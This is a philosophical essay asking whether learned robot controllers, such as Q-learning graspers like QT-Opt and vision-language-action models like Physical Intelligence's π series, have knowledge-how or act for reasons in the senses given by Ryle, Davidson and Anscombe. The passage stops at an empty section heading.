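# Whether learned robot controllers have knowledge-how or act for propositional reasons

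## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Suppose a robot arm has learned by trial and error to pick up mugs. When a mug stands close to the edge of a table, the arm pushes it a few centimetres inward before closing its gripper. A learned controller, a program that engineers train instead of writing rule by rule, turns the robot's sensor readings into these movements. In many such robots, the controller compares action values, which are estimates of how much reward each available movement will bring. The program may contain nothing resembling a sentence about mugs or edges. Whether the robot still knows how to do what it does, and whether it acts for reasons, are questions for two branches of philosophy that developed through the study of human beings.

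The current debate about knowing how began with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which opposed the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts. Ryle's position was widely accepted for a long time, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, epistemologists have seriously reopened the question only in the last twenty years. Modern work on acting for reasons owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. The standard examples in both debates are people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* mentions robots briefly, as a case that raises the same questions as animals and children, and then discusses only the animals. Any verdict on a learned robot controller therefore extends these theories beyond the cases they were developed for.

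### Two questions about one push

Whether a robot knows how to pick up mugs is a different question from whether it pushed this mug for a reason. Knowing how is a standing condition, which a person keeps while asleep, whereas acting for a reason belongs to a particular movement on one occasion. The two are easy to confuse because skilled behaviour usually looks reasonable.

Human cases show all four combinations of having or lacking know-how and acting or not acting for a reason. A waiter who has carried mugs for years sees one near the edge of a table and slides it inward because it might fall. He knows how to pick up mugs, and he moved this one for a reason. If his sleeve had instead caught the mug and dragged it inward while he reached for a spoon, he would still have known how to pick up mugs, but he would not have moved this one for a reason. A trainee in her first minute of operating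 a remote gripper does not yet know how to pick up a mug with it, but she can nudge one away from the edge with the gripper closed, and she does so because the mug might fall. A baby whose flailing arm knocks the mug to safety neither knows how to pick up mugs nor moves this one for a reason.

The trainee's case works only because the two questions concern different acts, picking up and pushing. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that whoever does something intentionally knows how to do it, so the trainee must at least know how to push. If both questions were about the push, and if acting for a reason is a way of acting intentionally, then it would be impossible to act for a reason without knowing how, and only the other three combinations would remain. On these assumptions, a robot that pushes for a reason also knows how to push, but showing that it knows how to grasp would not settle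 whether it pushes for a reason.

### Knowledge-how and intentional action

A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, such as that the mug is near the edge, and it can be true or false. An English speaker and a German speaker can assert the same proposition in different sentences. Knowledge-that is knowledge of a fact, and speakers report it with a that-clause, as in "the waiter knows that the mug is near the edge." Knowledge-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim or pick up a mug. Knowing how coffee smells does not count as knowledge-how in this sense, even though speakers also report it with the words "knows how."

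It is better to identify knowledge-how by what it does for those who have it, since this doesn't prejudge what it is. Habgood-Coote's *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions* lists three features that both camps accept in some form. People can't do something intentionally without knowing how to do it; they exercise this knowledge directly in acting, without contemplating it first; and the knowledge comes with an ability to cope with a wide range of situations. The third feature can be tested in a robot, which may grasp the mugs used in its training but fail with a mug lying on its side.

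Knowledge-how is close to ability, but the two are not the same. In a much-discussed example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps on the cigarette packet whenever she smokes, which she does without noticing. Susie reliably annoys Joe when she tries to, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him. Conversely, some philosophers hold that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can. Others reply that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the circumstances for using it. A controller's high success rate on mugs is therefore evidence of knowledge-how but not proof, because the controller could, like Susie, succeed through some feature of its movements that is unrelated to whatever guides them.

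An intentional action is, roughly, something an agent does on purpose. Getting the result one wanted is not enough. Someone who has to defuse a bomb and cuts the right wire by luck has not defused it intentionally, at least on the view that the philosopher John Gibbons defends with this example. Davidson, Anscombe and their successors disagree about what else is required, but they largely agree that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. On Davidson's view this is a single action, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. The robot's push likewise moves the mug inward, makes the mug safer and perhaps scratches the varnish. Someone who claims that the robot acted intentionally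 needs to say under which of these descriptions it did so.

### Reasons that favour, motivate or merely explain

"Reason" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes more confusion here than any other. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce obesity in children is a normative reason to introduce it. If the minister is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which does not count in favour of the tax. If she is honest and acts because the tax will reduce obesity, the same consideration is both a normative reason and her motivating reason.

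Some reasons do neither and merely explain. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing, but when he decides to kill her, he weighs what she has supposedly done, not his own state of belief. A robot's push has many merely explanatory reasons. One might be that its engineers subtracted reward for every mug that fell during training. Nobody doubts that such reasons exist, but citing them does not settle whether the robot pushed in the light of any consideration.

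Most accounts of acting for a reason require the agent to stand in some epistemic relation to the consideration she acts on, which means at least believing it. Some philosophers require knowledge when the consideration is a fact, because they think a belief that is true by luck cannot guide action. Suppose a person reads five o'clock from a stopped clock when it happens to be five, and leaves for an appointment. On this stricter view, the fact that it was five did not guide her. A robot whose depth camera had jammed on a reading of "two centimetres from the edge" would be in much the same position when a mug happened to be there. Many philosophers add that the agent must see something to be said for the action. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees no point in turning them on, and such a man does not seem to act for a reason. One could reasonably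 worry that a trained controller is a large collection of dispositions like his. Whether this worry is correct depends on what the controller contains, and on whether taking something to favour an action requires a judgement or only some simpler state, such as its seeming to favour the action.

Eliot Watkins (2024) argues in *Reasons for Non-Agents* that normative reasons can apply to things that are not agents, contrary to the standard view. He holds that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when smoke reaches them and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey. If he is right, a normative reason can apply to a thing that could never have a motivating reason.

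Watkins's claim that there can be normative reasons for a smoke detector is contested. *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes* (McHugh and Way, 2022) describes normative reasons as considerations that rationally support "responses we can give in light of them", and a smoke detector does not respond in light of anything. A popular condition on normative reasons, that a fact is a reason for you only if it could move you to act, also counts against the claim. Watkins thinks his conclusion is an especially serious problem for theories that explain normative reasons through the standards of good practical reasoning, since a detector does not reason. A defender of such a theory might reply that smoke is a reason for the owner to want a working alarm, and that "reason for the detector" is shorthand for this.

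The same dispute arises for the robot. However it is resolved, a reason can favour what an agent does without being the agent's reason for doing it, as in the case of the corrupt minister. So even if the mug's position was a good reason for the robot to push, the robot may not have pushed for that reason.

### Three meanings of "propositional reason"

The question of whether the robot had a propositional reason might be about the reason itself, what the robot can say, or how the robot represents the reason internally.

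Applied to the reason itself, "propositional" means that reasons are facts or propositions. This is close to the standard view of normative reasons. For example, "the weather is a reason to visit the island" can be rephrased as "that the weather will be nice is a reason to visit", and if the weather will be bad, there is no such reason. Philosophers disagree about what facts are. Some identify them with true propositions, while others, including Jonathan Dancy, object that propositions represent the world and that reasons must be parts of the world. The older view of motivating reasons was that they are mental states, such as a desire together with a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons now counts this as a minority position, and its two main rivals hold that motivating reasons are facts, or that they are propositions which may be false.

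These views disagree about cases where the agent is mistaken. Suppose the depth camera gives the wrong distance and the robot pushes a mug that stood safely in the middle of the table. If motivating reasons must be facts, the robot had at most an apparent reason, but if they can be false propositions, it may have had a real one. Allowing false propositions makes some statements sound odd. For example, it sounds inconsistent to say that a man's reason for hurrying was that the shop was about to close, and then to add that it was not about to close. These views are about what a reason is, and they leave open what has to happen inside an agent that acts for one.

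On another reading, a propositional reason is one that the agent can state. The best evidence that this reading is distinct comes from the debate about knowledge-how, where several writers have argued that skilled people often cannot explain what they do. Habgood-Coote describes a climber who can work out how to scale a hard wall only when the holds are in front of her, and who could not explain the method away from the rock. Jason Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his technique and say that this is how he fights a left-hander. Stanley thinks the boxer knows a proposition but can express it only by pointing to a demonstration. Others conclude that such knowledge is not propositional at all. Both sides can agree that knowing how to do something differs from knowing how to explain it. A similar gap seems possible for reasons, because someone may respond to a consideration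 without having the words for it.

"Propositional reason" can also mean a reason that the agent represents in a sentence-like format. A representation's content is how it presents the world as being, and its format is the kind of vehicle that carries that content. A sentence, a map and a number can all carry the information that the mug is two centimetres from the edge. Work on animals comes closest to testing whether acting for reasons requires a particular format. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an agent can act for reasons of her own without conceptualising them, and Christine Korsgaard and others hold that animals act on simpler representations that resemble perceptions. Philosophers in an opposing tradition hold that agency requires the capacity to act on arguments, or to have beliefs in a demanding sense. This dispute is about concepts, and a creature might have concepts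 without sentence-like representations. But if Hurley is right that acting for reasons does not require concepts, it is harder to insist that it requires sentence-like representations.

Simple machines show how much the three meanings differ. If Watkins is right, the fact that there is smoke is a reason for the smoke detector to sound, though the detector can neither state that fact nor represent it in a sentence. An old-fashioned robot program might store the formula NEAR(mug, edge) and contain a rule that triggers a push whenever the formula is present. The program has a sentence-like representation but, without a speech system, cannot state anything.

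A writer who switches between the meanings can therefore easily reach either verdict on the robot. One might argue that the robot cannot act for reasons because reasons are propositions and its controller contains only numbers. The first premise is about what reasons are, and the second is about format. Connecting them requires the further claim that only a sentence-like vehicle can relate an agent to a proposition, and that claim is what is in dispute. The argument that the robot had no reason because it cannot say why it pushed has the same gap, since it assumes that having a reason requires being able to state it.

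The quick argument in the robot's favour is no better. On this argument, the mug's being near the edge was a reason to push it, the cameras registered that it was near the edge, and the push followed, so the robot acted for that reason. If Watkins is right about the first premise, the same reasoning implies that a smoke detector acts for a reason when it registers smoke and sounds its alarm. Someone who accepts the argument for the robot must accept it for the detector too, or say what the robot has that the detector lacks. Adding a speech system that answers "because it was near the edge" would not obviously provide what is missing, since the system might give that answer whatever had guided the arm.

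The question of whether knowledge-how is propositional similarly divides into two. Habgood-Coote, following Ephraim Glick, separates what knowledge-how is knowledge of from the kind of relation the knower has to it. One could hold that knowing how to swim is a relation to propositions about ways of swimming, and also that this relation is a practical capacity quite unlike ordinary knowledge of facts. So discovering that a robot's skill is a capacity would not by itself show that the skill doesn't involve propositions.

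Of the four main accounts, two concern acting for reasons and two concern knowledge-how. One holds that intentional action requires reasons the agent could give, and another that being able to predict outcomes is enough for acting for reasons. A third holds that knowledge-how is knowledge of facts, and the fourth that it is a trained capacity. The kind of controller matters because the same push can satisfy an account in one robot and fail it in another. One robot may compare stored values, another may output movements without consulting any values, and a third may predict what each movement would cause.

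## How a learned controller selects a movement

The arm's controller has to turn a camera image of the table into a movement several times a second. There are different ways to do this, and only some use action values while the robot is running. The clearest case is a robot that learned its action values by trial and error and uses them to select every movement.

### States, actions and rewards

Such a robot learns through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, presents this as a type of problem in which an agent has to work out how to behave by trying things in an environment that responds to it. The terms "agent" and "action" imply less here than they do in philosophy. "Agent" means whatever does the learning, and Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, quotes a standard textbook that counts "any decisions we want to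 learn how to make" as actions. Calling the arm an agent that performs actions in this sense does not settle whether it acts intentionally.

At each step the controller receives a state, which describes the current situation. For the arm, this might be a camera image and the height of the gripper. The controller then outputs an action, such as moving the gripper three centimetres to the left. The surroundings change, and the controller receives the next state and a reward. The reward is a single number, calculated by a rule that engineers write. For example, lifting a mug might earn 1 and everything else 0. The controller gets no information about which action would have been best in the long run.

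A policy is the mapping from states to actions that the controller follows, and training is meant to produce a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Most methods give less weight to later reward by multiplying it by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the factor can be understood as an interest rate, as the chance of surviving another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite.

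Reward is different from value. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not. Grinding still has a high expected value because it is necessary for drinking the coffee. Pushing a mug away from the edge is like grinding the beans, since it brings no reward by itself.

The action-value function Q makes this precise. For a policy π, its definition is:

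Qπ(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The value of action a in state s is the average discounted sum of the rewards the controller receives if it takes a in s and then follows policy π. E denotes the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps.

Now suppose a mug stands near the edge and the arm can either grasp it directly or push it inward first. An attempted grasp ends the trial, whether or not it succeeds. A grasp near the edge succeeds 60% of the time, so its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. A push always moves the mug to where a grasp succeeds 90% of the time, so a grasp there has a value of 0.90.

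To put a value on the push, one has to assume something about what the robot does next. The Bellman optimality equation assumes that it always continues in the best way available. Writing Q∗ for the values under the best possible policy, and s′ for the state that follows, the equation is:

Q∗(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′

The value of an action is the average of its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A push earns no immediate reward, and the best next action is a grasp worth 0.90, its chance of success. With a discount of 0.9, the value of pushing is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. Since 0.81 is higher than 0.60, the robot pushes.

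This result depends on the discount factor as well as the mug. If the engineers had set the factor to 0.6, the push would be worth only 0.54 and the robot would grasp straight away. In this example, the robot chooses the push only when the factor is above two-thirds.

### Learning the values by trial and error

The robot does not know these probabilities in advance. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the controller stores an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every step:

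Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current estimates. The learning rate α (alpha) determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the robot's stored value for pushing a mug near the edge is 0.40, its stored value for grasping from the safer position is 0.90, and the learning rate is 0.5. The robot pushes, receives a reward of 0 and finds the mug in the safer position. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which exceeds the stored value for pushing by 0.41. The robot adds half of this difference to the old value, so the new value is 0.40 + 0.205 = 0.605.

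If the stored value of a direct grasp is 0.60, this one update reverses the robot's preference, so that pushing now scores slightly higher than grasping, although the robot has not yet lifted the mug on this trial. Two more pushes would raise the estimated value of pushing to about 0.71 and then 0.76, and further pushes would bring it closer to 0.81. Haas illustrates this kind of learning with weather forecasts. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can correct the method behind Monday's forecast without waiting for Saturday.

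A robot that always took the action with the highest stored value would never have made that first push, because grasping had a higher value at the time. Designers therefore make a learning robot explore, sometimes trying actions with lower estimated values.

Estimates also fluctuate when outcomes are uncertain. With a learning rate of 0.5, one successful grasp near the edge would raise a stored value from 0.60 to 0.80, while one failure would instead lower it to 0.30. These changes balance out on average, but designers usually choose much smaller learning rates so that a single trial has less effect.

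The value of 0.60 also doesn't reflect why grasps fail. It would be the same whether the four failures in ten knocked the mug off the table or let it slip from the gripper and stay safely where it was, because both kinds of failure earn 0 and end the trial. If engineers deducted 1 for every fall, the grasp would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 in the first case and still 0.60 in the second. But a grasp that never causes a fall and slips four times in five would also be worth 0.20. Someone who says that the robot pushed because the mug might fall is therefore citing a risk that the two values the robot compared do not distinguish from other kinds of failure. Whether an action value could still represent that risk depends on what gives the value its content.

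### Value-based, policy-only and planning controllers

The robot in the example has a value-based controller, which picks a movement by comparing stored action values. A policy-only controller goes directly from the camera image to a movement. It uses no numbers corresponding to 0.81 or 0.60 when it pushes the mug. A planning controller has a model of its surroundings that predicts what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. Before moving, it might predict that a push will leave the mug further from the edge and that a direct grasp may knock it off, and then choose between these outcomes.

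Kaelbling and colleagues point out that planning in artificial intelligence needs a model of how actions change states, and Haas adds that a reinforcement learner may build such a model but doesn't have to. The robot in the mug example has no model. It stores the value of pushing but no prediction of where the mug will be afterwards. If the value of an outcome suddenly changes, a planner can take the change into account at once, while a controller with stored values has to learn again.

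The three kinds of controller can be combined. For example, a planning controller might predict a few steps ahead and then use stored values to judge the positions it would reach. The classification covers how a controller selects movements while the robot is working, not how it was trained. Three robots with different kinds of controller could push the same mugs in the same way, so telling them apart takes more than watching them. One has to look at the program or test the robots in new conditions.

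Many policy-only controllers are trained by a process that uses values. In actor-critic training, engineers train the policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Suppose that when a mug is near the edge, the actor currently pushes it half the time and grasps it directly the other half. If a push is worth 0.81 and a direct grasp 0.60, the critic's estimate should be the average, 0.705. An action's advantage is its value minus this average, so a push has an advantage of 0.105 and a direct grasp has an advantage of -0.105. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, until the actor nearly always pushes.

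After training, the actor can run alone, and engineers often discard the critic. Deleting it does not change the robot's movements, provided the robot has stopped learning. The critic's values strongly influenced how the actor developed, but once the critic is deleted, the robot no longer contains them as a separate component.

Imitation training may involve no values. Operators steer the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then train a network to produce the recorded movement when it receives the matching image. This is supervised learning, in which every input comes with a correct output, and it needs no reward. An operator may have pushed a mug inward because it might fall, but the recording contains only the images and the movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence,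 note that small errors compound in controllers trained this way, and that such controllers can at best match the people they imitate.

The claim that a robot's reasons are encoded as action values can therefore be literally true of only some robots, such as those with a value-based controller or a planner that uses action values. If a robot runs only the actor from actor-critic training, the values were in another component, which may no longer exist. A robot trained purely by imitation may never have had any. A defender of the claim could reply that all these robots behave as if they were comparing values. Even if they do, an observer can say the same of anything that reliably does well at a task, so it is not evidence about what guides the robot.

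### A robot that searches for the highest value

QT-Opt, a grasping system, is an example of a value-based controller. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained it on more than 580,000 grasps, which seven robot arms collected over four months. Each arm reached into a bin of varied objects and received a reward of 1 if it was holding something above a certain height at the end of the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also deducted 0.05 for every time step to encourage faster grasps. The arms first followed a simple hand-written program that succeeded 15–30% of the time. The researchers switched to the learned controller once its success rate reached 50%.

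QT-Opt uses a neural network with 1.2 million adjustable parameters instead of a table of values, because the camera almost never produces the same image twice. The network takes an image, the gripper's height, whether the gripper is open, and one candidate movement, and it estimates that movement's value. Candidates include shifting or turning the gripper, opening or closing it, and ending the attempt.

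Because the gripper can move any distance in any direction, the controller can't score every possible movement. At each step, it draws 64 candidates at random and scores them with its value network. It then draws another 64 from the region around the best six, scores those, and uses the scores to choose a movement. The search is approximate, so it may miss the best movement. Kalashnikov and colleagues used this search both to calculate targets during training and to select movements on the real robots. The system has no separate actor, so it depends on the value network to choose movements.

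The trained QT-Opt system succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects not used in training. An earlier system, which predicted only whether the next grasp would succeed, managed 78%. The two had learned from different data, so the researchers also trained the earlier system on a suitable part of their own data. It then succeeded in 67% of grasps, compared with 87% for a version of QT-Opt trained only on previously collected grasps. The comparison still doesn't isolate the benefit of looking further ahead, because the earlier system also didn't control when its gripper opened and closed.

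In one trial the robot knocked over a ketchup bottle before picking it up. Like the push in the mug example, knocking the bottle over earned no reward of its own. Kalashnikov and colleagues explain that the robot did this to make the bottle easier to pick up, which is plausible as an account of why training produced the behaviour. At that moment the controller had a set of candidate movements with a number for each, and toppling the bottle must have been among the high-scoring ones. If any robot has reasons encoded as action values, one controlled by QT-Opt does.

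### Vision-language-action models

Many developers have since moved to vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements. According to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the turning point came in July 2023 with RT-2, a language model with image input that Google had trained to output robot actions directly. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that now use this design.

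Physical Intelligence's π0.6 is one such model. Its largest part is Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on large amounts of text and images. Physical Intelligence added a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces the movements, and trained the whole system on recordings of robots and more material from the web. When the robot receives an instruction such as "make me an espresso", the model first generates a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". It then generates a sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, at a rate of 50 per second. The description influences the movement, but that doesn't mean it gives the robot's reason for moving.

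The action expert generates a movement by gradually removing noise. In training, it receives recorded movements blended with random numbers and learns to predict the difference between the two. At run time, it starts from random numbers alone and turns them into a usable movement in a few steps. It does not generate and score alternative movements. Because π0.6 learned by supervised training, it is a policy-only controller with no value function in training or at run time.

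Its successor, π∗0.6, is more complicated because Amin and colleagues used values in its training. Robots attempted tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake. The researchers then trained a second network to estimate, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remained until the task was complete. Each remaining step lowers the value by 1 and a failed attempt lowers it by much more, so a high value means that success is near.

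This second network is a value function that estimates how good a situation is. It does not take a candidate movement as input, so it could not directly rank a push against a grasp. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an action-value function (Q-function), which does take a movement as input, would in principle be the better estimator, but they chose the simpler option because it proved reliable.

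The researchers judged movements by comparing the situations before and after them. Suppose the network estimates that 400 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 300 remain. The robot has used 50 steps but come 100 steps closer to finishing, so its movements have an advantage of +50. If the later estimate had been 380, the advantage would have been −30. They labeled each movement "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeded a threshold for the task. They then trained the vision-language-action model on all the recorded movements, including the label in the text input for most of them. From this, the model learned what movements with each label look like.

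This procedure is meant to trace a failure back to the movement that caused it. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the portafilter, the part that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may have made its mistake much earlier, by picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle. The output of a good value function would drop at the bad grasp, and the grasp would then receive a negative label.

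When π∗0.6 controls a robot, it always receives the text "Advantage: positive". In the procedure that Amin and colleagues describe, it no longer uses the value network at this stage, so deleting that network after training would not change how the robot moves. In its standard setting, π∗0.6 is therefore a policy-only controller, even though the values used in training made a large difference to what it does. On the espresso task and the hardest laundry task, training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The value network's estimates during training help explain why the robot moves as it does, in the same way as the engineers' choice of reward does.

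An optional setting makes this verdict less clear-cut. The researchers left out the label in 30% of training examples, so the model can also generate movements without one. At run time they can compare the movement it tends towards with the positive label to the one it tends towards without it, and exaggerate the difference. The underlying formula is:

new probability of a ∝ P(a) × [P(a | positive) / P(a)]^β

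The new probability of a movement is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by a ratio of how much more likely the positive label makes it. The exponent β (beta) on this ratio controls the strength of the effect.

In the mug example, suppose that half of the recorded movements near an edge were pushes and half were direct grasps, and that 80% of the pushes but 20% of the grasps had the positive label. Without a label, the model would push half of the time. With the positive label, it would push 80% of the time at the standard setting of β = 1, and about 94% of the time at β = 2.

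The ratio in the formula is higher for movements that were more likely to be labelled positive, and the labels came from the value function. With β above 1, information derived from values therefore directly affects the choice of movement. The model adjusts the single movement it is generating in the direction that the label favours. Unlike QT-Opt, it doesn't estimate any reward or score rival candidates. Amin and colleagues mostly use the standard setting of β, and moderately higher ones where they help.

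### After π∗0.6

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence presented π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026), a model trained to reproduce recorded movements, including many that π∗0.6 had made while learning by reinforcement. Each recording came with information about the speed of the attempt, and people added a quality score from 1 to 5 and noted any mistakes. At run time the model always receives a request for quality 5 and no mistakes. Neither the run-time procedure nor the training formula includes a value function. The value function of π∗0.6 still influenced π0.7 indirectly, by shaping movements that π0.7 learned to imitate.

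Ai and colleagues report that, in the company's own tests, π0.7 matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 at laundry, espresso and box assembly, and that it performed worse when they trained it without any recordings of earlier models working autonomously. This suggests that π0.7 inherited some skill from its predecessors. But the recordings included attempts by models that had not learned by reinforcement, so the test does not show how much the values contributed. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new some of π0.7's tasks were, since its training data included a robot arm putting a bottle into an air fryer, much as π0.7 later did with a sweet potato. That doubt concerns how widely the model can generalise, not how it selects a movement.

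π0.7 also has something in common with a planning controller. A separate image-generating model can produce pictures of what the robot's cameras should show in the near future, such as the fridge with its door open. The robot receives new pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds, and produces movements that lead towards the pictured scene. Ai and colleagues call the image generator a world model. But a planning controller predicts what various movements would cause and then chooses among them, whereas here the picture of the desired result comes first and the movement follows from it. The generator does not predict what would happen if the robot moved differently, and π0.7 can also run without the pictures. It is at most a partial planner.

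As of October 2026, π0.7 is the newest named model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases. That month, the company began offering its latest models to outside developers, who can adapt them with their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

Other vision-language-action systems may use values at run time. Amin and colleagues cite work in which a component trained by reinforcement learning selects or refines the movements the model proposes. If this component scores each proposal with a Q-function and the robot carries out the one with the highest score, the system as a whole is value-based, even though the model inside it is not. Developers are also likely to use more reinforcement learning in future. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, expects the field to settle on large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement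 learning in simulation. A robot trained this way might keep its value function to choose between proposed movements, or it might run without one, as π∗0.6 does.

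## The view that intentional action needs reasons the agent could give

If someone asks the waiter why he slid the mug inward, he can say that it might have fallen, but the robot arm that makes the same movement cannot give a reason. Many philosophers of action think this difference matters because they hold that a movement is an intentional action only if it is connected in the right way to the agent's own reasons for making it. Davidson explained this connection in terms of what causes the movement, and Anscombe in terms of what the agent knows about it while making it. Neither view requires the agent to state these reasons aloud, so the waiter's push would be just as intentional if nobody asked about it.

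### Davidson's causal theory

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason. Philosophers use the broader term "pro-attitude" for the first part of the pair, because it can be any attitude that makes an action appealing or required in the agent's eyes, such as feeling obliged to do it. Larry's desire and belief rationalise his trip, meaning that they show what he saw in going.

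Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would make the trip just as sensible, but Larry did not go for the soda. Davidson explains the difference by saying that Larry's desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go, and his desire for soda did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the reason he merely had. This is the best argument for the causal theory, and it applies to robots too. A robot's push could serve several goals, such as protecting the mug or clearing a space on the table, but the fact that it serves a goal doesn't show that the robot pushed in order to achieve that goal.

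Some of Davidson's opponents thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that nobody intentionally signals a turn without wanting or intending to. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. Nothing counts as a sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate events.

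A more serious problem is that a belief and a desire can cause the movement they rationalise without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Deviance can also occur after an intentional movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but he doesn't seem to have killed his victim intentionally.

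Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right kind of causal chain. Others have proposed that the movement must be sensitive to information about what needs to be done. The climber's movement was not, since his hand would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier. Harry Frankfurt argued against looking only at what comes before a movement, because in real action something guides the movement while it is under way. For cases like the pigs, a promising requirement is that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. Anscombe thought the whole search for the right causal connection was hopeless. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, quotes her reply that, whatever causal connection one found, one could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end.

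### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. If someone announces that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "Why?" can be a request for evidence, such as a sign that said so. If the lights go out, it is a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse. In Anscombe's sense, it is a request for the agent's reason, as when a man suddenly leaves a lecture and the answer is "He needed more coffee."

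Defining intentional action through reasons for acting would be circular if one could explain such reasons only through intentional action. Anscombe therefore described when the question "Why?" fails to apply. Singh gives the example of someone who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. Asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only say that he didn't know he was. He is therefore not spraying grass killer intentionally, although he is intentionally spraying his lawn and can say that he is doing so to kill the weeds. The question also fails to apply to the jerk that a person's body sometimes gives as they fall asleep, even though they know about it.

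The agent must also know what she is doing without observing it. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, describe a person who leans on a doorbell by accident. She may notice the noise and work out that she is the one ringing, but this doesn't make the ringing intentional. By contrast, someone who takes an onion from the cupboard while making risotto knows, without watching herself, that she is taking the onion in order to cut it and cutting it in order to make the risotto. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. On Kalis and Ometto's reading, the agent has this knowledge for as long as she is acting, and she need not have deliberated first.

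People can know what they are doing without looking. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, objects to the suggestion that they know this by feeling their limbs move. Such feedback takes some 20–50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher can know what she is going to write on the board before she begins. Feedback also doesn't provide the broad descriptions, mentioning a purpose, under which people typically know what they are doing. Someone may know that she is raising her arm without knowing which muscles she is contracting.

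Anscombe's own answer, which she took from Aquinas, is that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Singh explains that she meant a formal cause, which is roughly what makes something the kind of thing it is, rather than a cause that sets something in motion. When someone waves to get a friend's attention, her understanding of the wave as a way of getting it is part of what makes the movement that action. On this view, the reason is part of the action's structure, so there is no causal chain between the two that could go wrong. But Singh mentions an argument by Sarah Paul that non-causal theories face a deviance problem of their own.

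On Anscombe's view, a reason is whatever makes sense of the action from the agent's own perspective, so an agent cannot act for a reason that is hidden from her. Anscombe accepted this, and denied that psychoanalysis could reveal such a reason. Most philosophers now think, however, that people are sometimes wrong about why they acted. Davidson's theory allows for this, because a belief or desire can cause an action without the agent knowing about it. Davidson therefore requires only that the agent have a reason, while Anscombe also requires that she be in a position to give it.

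### What has to be propositional

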